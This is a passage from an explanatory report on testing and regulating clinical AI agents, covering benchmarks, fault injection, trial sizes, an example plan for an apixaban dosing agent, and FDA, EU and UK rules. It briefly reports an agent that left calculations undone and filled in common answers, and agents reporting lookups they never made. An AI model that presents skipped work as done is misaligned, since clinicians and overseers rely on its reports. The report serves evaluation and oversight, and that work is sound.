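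*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whole agents on a broad range of work. The first version, in June 2026, had 54 tasks in seven categories, and the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, completed about 42% of them. The current version has 75 tasks in nine categories, including correcting X-ray reports, finding tumour areas in pathology slides, answering questions about MRI scans, and finding errors in a patient database. The agent gets a short statement of the goal and works out the method itself. Each task is marked pass or fail against strict standards. On a CT scan, for instance, the agent has to get every abnormality label right.

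| Model | Tasks completed, of 75 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43 (57.3%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38 (50.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38 (50.7%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 31 (41.3%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 (34.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 (32.0%) |

Newer models clearly did better, but each agent tried each task only once. The 95% intervals are about 46% to 68% for Opus 5.5 and about 40% to 62% for GPT-6 Astra, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Results also varied a lot by type of task. Opus 5.5 passed nine of ten pathology tasks, but no agent passed more than three of ten CT tasks or two of ten MRI tasks.

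There is good reason to test agents under a realistic workload, because short tasks alone can miss some failures. In one comparison within the benchmark, Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave the agents 51 database questions, first split into five tasks and then all together. Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly both ways. Opus 5 fell from 48 correct answers to 27 when it got the questions all together, because it left 24 calculations undone and filled in the most common answers from the training examples.

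Before adding a task, Liu, Zhang and colleagues also read the agents' transcripts, and they sent the task back for redesign if it had a shortcut or more than one defensible answer. A hospital should do the same with its own test cases.

### Faults and repeated runs

Fault injection should start from cases that the agent solves when everything works. The recovery rate is then

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{runs with the right outcome despite the fault}}{\text{runs in which the fault reached the agent}}.$$

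The recovery rate should count only runs in which the agent called the broken tool, because an agent that never calls it hasn't recovered from anything. For tasks that change the patient record, a run should count as a recovery only if the record ends up correct, as in MedToolFault. Testers should also divide the runs where the agent didn't recover into those where it reported a problem and those where it gave a confident wrong answer. An agent that recovers 70% of the time and otherwise asks for help is much safer than one that recovers 80% of the time and otherwise gives wrong doses. The faults should include plausible false values, because agents handle these much worse than explicit error messages.

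Running the same case several times shows how consistent the agent is. If testers run every case $k$ times, a strict measure is

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{cases with the right answer on all } k \text{ runs}}{\text{all cases}}.$$

Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times each on 148 cases. They chose the set to include more cases that called for deferral. The table includes three of the systems.

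| Model | Average accuracy | Right all three times | Same wrong verdict all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.7% | 64.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8% | 63.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.6% | 48.0% | 20.9% |

Opus 4.8 was right all three times on more than the 38% of cases expected if its runs had been independent and all cases equally hard. Most of its errors therefore recur across runs, so repeating the question won't reveal them. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict three times on 68.9% of cases, but 30% of those verdicts were wrong. Agreement between runs is worth measuring, but a hospital shouldn't use it as proof that an answer is right.

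*The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan used the expected components in all four runs of 12 of the 13 scenarios. That is encouraging, but a component that works 80% of the time would still pass all four runs 41% of the time. The platform went live on the hospital's network on 14 September 2026.

### How many cases are enough?

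A small test without a harmful error says very little about how often such errors occur. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Cases with no harmful error | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
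| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an agent makes no harmful errors in 300 cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its harmful error rate is about 1%. One harmful error raises the bound to about 1.6%. Repeated runs on the same patient don't count as new cases. If an agent tends to repeat its errors when rerun, 300 runs on 100 patients with no harmful errors are closer to 100 cases than to 300, and the bound is closer to 3%.

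Comparing two agents also takes more cases than many benchmarks have. Chatrath and colleagues compared every pair of systems on their 148 cases. Only 11 of the 120 pairs differed significantly, and none did after correction for the number of comparisons.

The choice of test patients also affects the measured error rate. A random sample would contain few people with a creatinine of exactly 1.5 mg/dL or a weight of 60 kg, where a small error changes the dose, so a good test includes extra borderline cases like these. The overall error rate then no longer applies to ordinary patients. Suppose the agent gets 10% of borderline cases wrong and 1% of the others. If half the test cases are borderline, the measured rate is 5.5%, but the rate in practice would be about 1.5% if only 5% of real patients are borderline.

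### Silent running beside normal care

In silent running, the agent works on current patients' cases at the site where it will be used, but clinicians don't see its output and nothing it produces affects care. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* says this phase has received less attention than development or formal clinical evaluation. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), there are no clear guidelines for it, and studies vary widely in their methods and measures.

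The atrial fibrillation review recommends checking whether the necessary data are available in time, how long the model takes, how well it performs in different groups of patients, and how often it is used on patients it wasn't designed for. For the apixaban agent, a pharmacist could work out each dose without seeing the agent's answer and then compare the two. Live running can reveal problems that don't show up in old records. For example, a creatinine result in last year's chart may not have arrived until two hours after the doctor prescribed.

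Some studies use "shadow mode" more loosely. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* uses it for a comparison of 493 past admissions, in which a model's antibiotic choices matched a set of prescribing rules more often than the clinicians' did. The study warns that this isn't evidence of safety or clinical benefit, and calls for a prospective silent phase followed by a trial.

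Silent running can't show how clinicians will respond to the agent. It is also a poor test of orders, because the agent must not place real ones. The hospital could instead send the agent's orders to a copy of the record system, as PhysicianBench does for each task.

### Pilots and trials with clinicians

Several hospitals have tried language models inside their record systems without a controlled comparison. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a trial in Belgium in which 28 physicians used an assistant that retrieved patient data, hospital documents and medical literature. They had 482 conversations with it in a month, and 64% used it daily. High use shows that physicians found it convenient, but not that its answers were right. *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic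 medical record* (Rodriguez-Nava, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at Stanford that judged whether blood cultures were appropriate. Their sensitivity was high but their specificity was low, and the wording of the prompt affected the results.

The largest randomised study in this report tested a prompted model and described no tools, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without GPT-4o. The model read the officers' notes and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The main analysis included 9,347 of the 9,691 patients.

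Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no clear effect on patients, but clinicians in the AI group wrote better notes and treatment plans. Reviewers rated 4.2% of 1,000 pieces of advice that carried a red signal as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

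*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* had already reviewed 1,469 records made in 2024 at 16 Kenyan clinics, apparently with an earlier version of this tool. The model gave harmful advice in 115 records, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. It also removed an existing risk in 118 records. Testing the model alone would not have shown how often clinicians accepted its harmful advice.

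The trial also shows how many patients such studies need. To detect a fall in an event's rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% power, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients. For a fall from 2% to 1%, this is about 2,300 per group. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so Agweyu and colleagues multiplied by 1.5, and they also allowed for losing 10% of patients. That gives about 7,700 in total, and they aimed for 9,000. A fall from 2% to 1.5% would need about 36,000. For rare events such as death, they cite an estimate of more than 100,000.

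Smaller studies therefore measure clinicians' decisions instead of patients' health. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* comes closer to the full sequence. It tested a stroke system on past cases from several sources, then in 2025 randomised new patients' cases to be reviewed by 12 physicians with or without AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared ways for 70 clinicians to work with AI on diagnoses. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* used simulated patients and measured both whether the AI made physicians more accurate and whether they submitted its wrong suggestions. Any trial of an agent should include the second measure.

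### An example plan for the apixaban agent

The plan below is an illustration. The pass marks are not an accepted standard, and a hospital would have to set its own.

| Test | Cases | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each tool on local data | 300 local patients | No result from the wrong patient; the newest creatinine, with its unit and date, in at least 297 |
| Routing and arguments | 200 cases, four lookups each | Every necessary call right in at least 190 cases; no wrong patient number |
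| Whole agent | 300 cases, half of them borderline | No harmful dose; $h$ of 2% or less; no more than two points below the agent with correct routing |
| Fault injection | 50 cases for each of six faults | Recovery in at least 80% of runs; no confident wrong dose; no duplicate order |
| Repeated runs | 100 cases, five runs each | The right dose all five times in at least 95 |
| Silent running | 1,000 consecutive patients | No harmful recommendation; an answer before the doctor prescribes in at least 95% |
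| Controlled trial | About 1,300 prescriptions | Wrong doses fall from 10% to 5%; clinicians rarely accept a wrong suggestion |

The last row assumes that 10% of doses are wrong without the agent. The formula then gives about 430 prescriptions per group, or 650 after the same allowance for clustering by clinician. This is far fewer than a trial would need to show an effect on strokes or bleeding.

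A rule that allows no harmful errors will sometimes reject a good agent and accept a worse one. With 300 cases, an agent that makes a harmful error in one case per 1,000 passes 74% of the time. An agent that makes harmful errors five times as often still passes 22% of the time. This is one reason the silent run is larger. The second agent would pass it less than 1% of the time.

### What to retest after a change

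A test result applies to the particular combination of model, prompt, tools and data that was tested. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that model providers release new versions, organisations adjust their prompts, and document collections change. It recommends running an altered system in the background for high-risk uses, then releasing it on a limited scale with stopping rules set in advance. The tests to repeat depend on what changed.

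| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or version | Every test through silent running |
| New prompt or harness | Routing, whole agent, faults and repeated runs |
| Updated drug label or other database | The lookup, and every case that depends on the changed text |
| New tool, or a new description of an old one | That tool, then routing on all cases |
| New record system or laboratory units | Every tool that reads the record, the whole agent, and a short silent run |
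| New permission, such as placing orders | Everything, including the trial |

Adding a tool can affect unrelated cases, because an attractive description can lead the agent to call the new tool instead of the right one. Changing the harness may matter less for accuracy. When Chatrath and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in three harnesses, its accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 66.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. But across their 16 systems, how well the cited evidence supported each claim depended more on the harness than on the model, so a new harness could make answers harder to check.

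Testers should run the old and new versions of the agent on the same cases and read every answer that changed from right to wrong. If the number of right answers rises from 280 to 285 out of 300, the new version may have fixed 15 errors and introduced 10, one of which could be a dangerous overdose.

The answer key may need updating too. For example, after the FDA changed the apixaban label's advice on clarithromycin, an agent that followed the new label would lose points under an old key. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that language models that grade the answers may also keep applying outdated criteria unless they are regularly revalidated.

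Repeating a full trial for every model version is unrealistic. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled patients between April and July 2025 and published in June 2026, by which time newer models had overtaken GPT-4o. They describe their result as a benchmark for its time. A practical compromise is to repeat the trial when clinicians will use the agent differently, and to rely on the earlier tests and close monitoring when only the model changes. Little evidence yet shows how well this works, since *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found few studies of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire their models.

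## What do regulators require before such an agent is used?

As of December 2026, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom had no separate approval process for clinical agents. Ordinary medical device law applies, and its requirements depend mainly on what the manufacturer intends the software to do. Two agents with nearly the same tools can therefore face very different requirements.

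| | In force in December 2026 | Not in force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Device law, with an exemption for some decision support software | Any rules specific to generative AI or agents |
| European Union | The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) | The AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices, which start on 2 August 2028 |
| United Kingdom | Existing medical device regulations | Changes that a national commission recommended in September 2026 |

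### Which part is the device?

The FDA looks at each function of a product separately. An agent can combine a function that legally counts as a medical device, such as measuring a tumour on a scan, with one that does not, such as listing the guidelines for treating it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) refers such products to a separate policy, under which the agency assesses the device function.

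Most manufacturers will build on another company's language model. According to the law firm Covington & Burling's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA expects the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, not just the model inside it. By the same logic, an authorised X-ray classifier doesn't make the agent that calls it an authorised device, because the agent might send it the wrong kind of image or misinterpret the result, as Meissa did with its localisation tool. A hospital that connects a general-purpose model to its own tools may create a combination that no company has submitted to a regulator.

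Device law works best when a manufacturer can state one purpose and test the software for it. An agent chooses its own steps, so there are far too many paths to test individually. ReflecTool's twelve tools allow 22,620 sequences of one to four calls, without counting the different arguments each call can take.

An agent can also move from an exempt function to a regulated one in one conversation. In the FDA's examples, software that uses a hospital patient's daily blood tests to suggest several options for intravenous fluids can be exempt. Software that uses a day's series of troponin results to estimate the size of a heart attack is a device, because the FDA treats such repeated measurements as a "pattern". An agent with a laboratory search tool could do both. The manufacturer can state that the agent is only for the first use but would need a technical restriction to prevent the second.

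### The four tests in the United States

In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in guidance dated 29 January 2026, which is not legally binding. The software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
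2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as laboratory results, clinical guidelines or drug labels.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Under the third test, a list of treatment options qualifies, but a single specific instruction doesn't. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements.

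The apixaban agent would probably benefit from this policy, because it reads individual laboratory results and a drug label, and the label gives one dose for the patient. The FDA's examples of non-device functions also include prescription drug advice that is consistent with the drug's current FDA-approved label. An agent built around the 2014 label wouldn't fit that example.

The table applies the FDA's criteria to several possible agents. The agency hasn't ruled on these exact products.

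| What the agent does | Likely position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for atrial fibrillation from guidelines | Exempt | The clinician chooses from several options |
| Gives a clinician the apixaban dose from the current label | Exempt or not enforced | Only one dose is appropriate |
| Suggests follow-up options from a radiologist's report | Exempt | It uses the report and not the image |
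| Measures the optic disc in a photograph | Device | It analyses an image |
| Warns that a patient may have sepsis | Device | The decision is urgent |
| Tells a patient what insulin dose to take | Device | The user isn't a health professional |
| Decides on a drug and orders it | Probably outside the exemption | It acts instead of recommending |

The first three rows also depend on the clinician being able to review the basis for the advice. None of the four criteria sets a maximum error rate. An exempt agent may therefore be used in patient care without the FDA having checked how often it retrieves the wrong creatinine value.

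### What happens if the agent reads images?

An agent that analyses medical images fails the first test, even if a clinician reviews everything it produces. The FDA counts measuring a structure or deciding whether it looks normal as analysis. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of slides for an FDA webinar, gives the example of software that proposes a treatment plan for cognitive impairment from a patient's diagnosis and other details. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for this software, but if it also analyses a PET scan, it remains a regulated device.

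A commercial version of Zhang and colleagues' glaucoma agent would therefore be a device. It would still be one without its three segmenters, because the language model also reads the photograph. By contrast, the FDA's list of exempt functions includes software that takes a glaucoma diagnosis from the record and gives the clinician a prioritised list of treatments.

A company could try to keep image analysis out of its agent by using results from a separate, authorised product. The FDA accepts as medical information a radiologist's report or a summary of the output from legally marketed computer-aided detection (CAD) software, such as "twelve CAD annotations are present". It generally accepts results from other devices too, if they are used in line with the labelling. An agent that reads such a result in the patient's record could pass the first test. This is less clear if the agent itself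 sends the image to the detection software, because image analysis is then arguably one of the agent's functions.

The easiest way to qualify for the exemption is to give the agent only the written finding. This creates an incentive to leave out the most useful safeguard in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which was having the agent compare a suspicious outline with the image.

### Can the clinician review the basis?

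For the fourth test, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state who the intended users and patients are, what information the software needs, and how its developers built and validated it. The output should also show which data are missing, corrupted or unexpected. For the apixaban patient, a good answer would show the creatinine result and the dosing rule, and link to the current label. The FDA suggests this kind of link for drug interaction alerts and names DailyMed as a suitable source.

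An agent that relies on published studies has to do more than cite them. In one of the FDA's examples, software ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. The software fails the test because clinicians can't open the full reports and it doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient.

Another example, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails partly because the clinician doesn't learn enough about the data behind the algorithm or about which variables influenced the advice. This could be a serious obstacle for agents whose advice comes from a commercial language model itself, since clinicians may know little about the model's training data. An agent that applies a published dosing rule is in a better position, because the clinician can check the rule.

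Urgent decisions don't meet the fourth test because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time for a review. The FDA cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, and notes that it gets worse under time pressure.

The test is weak when a tool fails silently. An agent can display the creatinine value it used with no sign that the laboratory filed it under the wrong patient, and its explanation may leave out a conflict between the tools' results and its own first reading. Meeting the FDA's recommendations makes review possible but doesn't show that clinicians will find such errors.

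### Updating a model or a tool

A US manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and what risks they might create. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. According to Covington, the first such plans date from as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

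A plan of this kind suits a predictable change, such as a new edition of a drug label. The manufacturer could promise to repeat the affected tests and to keep the old version in use if any dose is wrong. Planning for a new language model would be much harder, because its effects on tool choice may be impossible to predict. Letting the agent order drugs would probably go beyond such a plan, because it changes what the device is for.

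The model's developer may also change the model before the device manufacturer is ready. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, advises manufacturers to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. The FDA has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with it, including their commitments to announce updates, for device manufacturers to cite in applications. Developers may have little reason to do so, and the agency has asked what would make such a file useful.

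These plans apply only to regulated devices. If an agent is exempt, its developer doesn't need the FDA's permission to replace the model, so the hospital may have to decide whether to repeat the earlier tests.

### Two sets of rules in the European Union

The MDR has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess it. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

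The apixaban agent would therefore probably need an outside assessment in the EU, even though the FDA might not regulate it. Its class could be higher than IIa, since a wrong dose can cause a stroke or severe bleeding. A tool that only retrieves the drug label for a clinician is less likely to be a device, because it doesn't work out anything about a particular patient.

The AI Act will add requirements. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment. The political agreement of May 2026 kept medical devices in this category, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, although some in the industry had hoped they would be left out.

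The agreement did give manufacturers more time. According to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, the amended Act's high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the categories listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product laws such as the MDR. The date for medical devices is therefore a year later than the original deadline in DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*. However, Annex III includes emergency patient triage, so a company developing a triage agent may have to comply by the 2027 date.

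The future requirements include risk management, automatic logs and human oversight. The logs are especially useful for agents because reviewers can use them to find lookups that an agent reported but never made. The Act also requires a design that helps the system's overseers stay aware of automation bias. According to IntuitionLabs, manufacturers can show compliance with both laws in one assessment.

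The rules could change again before 2028. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) describes a separate European Commission proposal, dated 16 December 2025, to simplify the MDR. If the proposal becomes law, it may remove medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

### Recommendations in the United Kingdom

The UK also regulates healthcare AI under its medical device rules. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up a national commission to recommend changes. The commission's call for evidence received 761 responses, and HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents didn't consider the current framework sufficient. This was an open call, so the figure doesn't represent clinicians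 or the public as a whole.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September. They cover a future framework for healthcare AI in general and have no legal force by themselves. The government said its response would follow separately.

### Should an agent be approved more like a doctor?

The FDA opened this debate with a discussion paper in August 2026. The agency's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper proposes no policy change.

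One idea in the paper is to evaluate generative AI somewhat as medical authorities evaluate clinicians. According to Innolitics, the paper's sources include a proposal by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel for licensing clinical AI. Supporters reason that no test can cover every request to an open-ended agent, just as no exam covers every patient a doctor might meet. A manufacturer would instead test broad abilities, confirm them in increasingly realistic settings, and keep checking after release. For agents, these abilities would include recognising tool errors and stopping for human approval before an irreversible action.

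The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the agent acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. In the FDA's examples, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection carries less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. This approach allows for supervised autonomy, where an agent takes some actions under a clinician's oversight.

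The argument for validating each function separately is that an agent's performance on one task is a poor predictor of its performance on another, as the uneven results across scenarios in CliniCARE-Bench suggest. A doctor's licence is informative partly because people with similar training tend to have similar skills, which may not be true of agents.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how to write design requirements for software with varied outputs. Manufacturers normally derive their pass marks from these requirements. Lenz adds that the proposed tests are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, under new names.

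But testing functions separately isn't enough for an agent, because the controller can choose the wrong tool even when every tool works. A sensible compromise would be to authorise a short list of functions, restrict the agent to the tools they require, and test the whole system on each function. Innolitics describes a product like this, made by the company UpDoc, that the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines what the system does. But the news site MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The two accounts may differ over whether a product counts as a regulated use of generative AI when its language model doesn't make the clinical decision.

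Another dispute is over how much evidence a manufacturer should have before release. The FDA asked whether it could accept more uncertainty at that stage in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before release tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch problems that nobody predicted. Lenz points out that the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to adopt them.

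Monitoring also finds errors only after patients have faced the risk. Even an agent that made no harmful errors in 300 test cases could make as many as 100 in its first 10,000 patients. Monitoring could miss some of these if it relied on the agent's own reports. Relying on monitoring seems more reasonable for an agent that lists treatment options than for one that places orders.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports grading risk by how independently a device acts and what consequences could follow, but warns that poorly designed rules could delay useful products and discourage investment. It also wants the framework to exclude software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. That boundary is hard to maintain in an agent, because an exempt drug lookup can pass a wrong value to a regulated function.

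The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS. AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). But new guidance could still take some time. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed years later, according to Covington.
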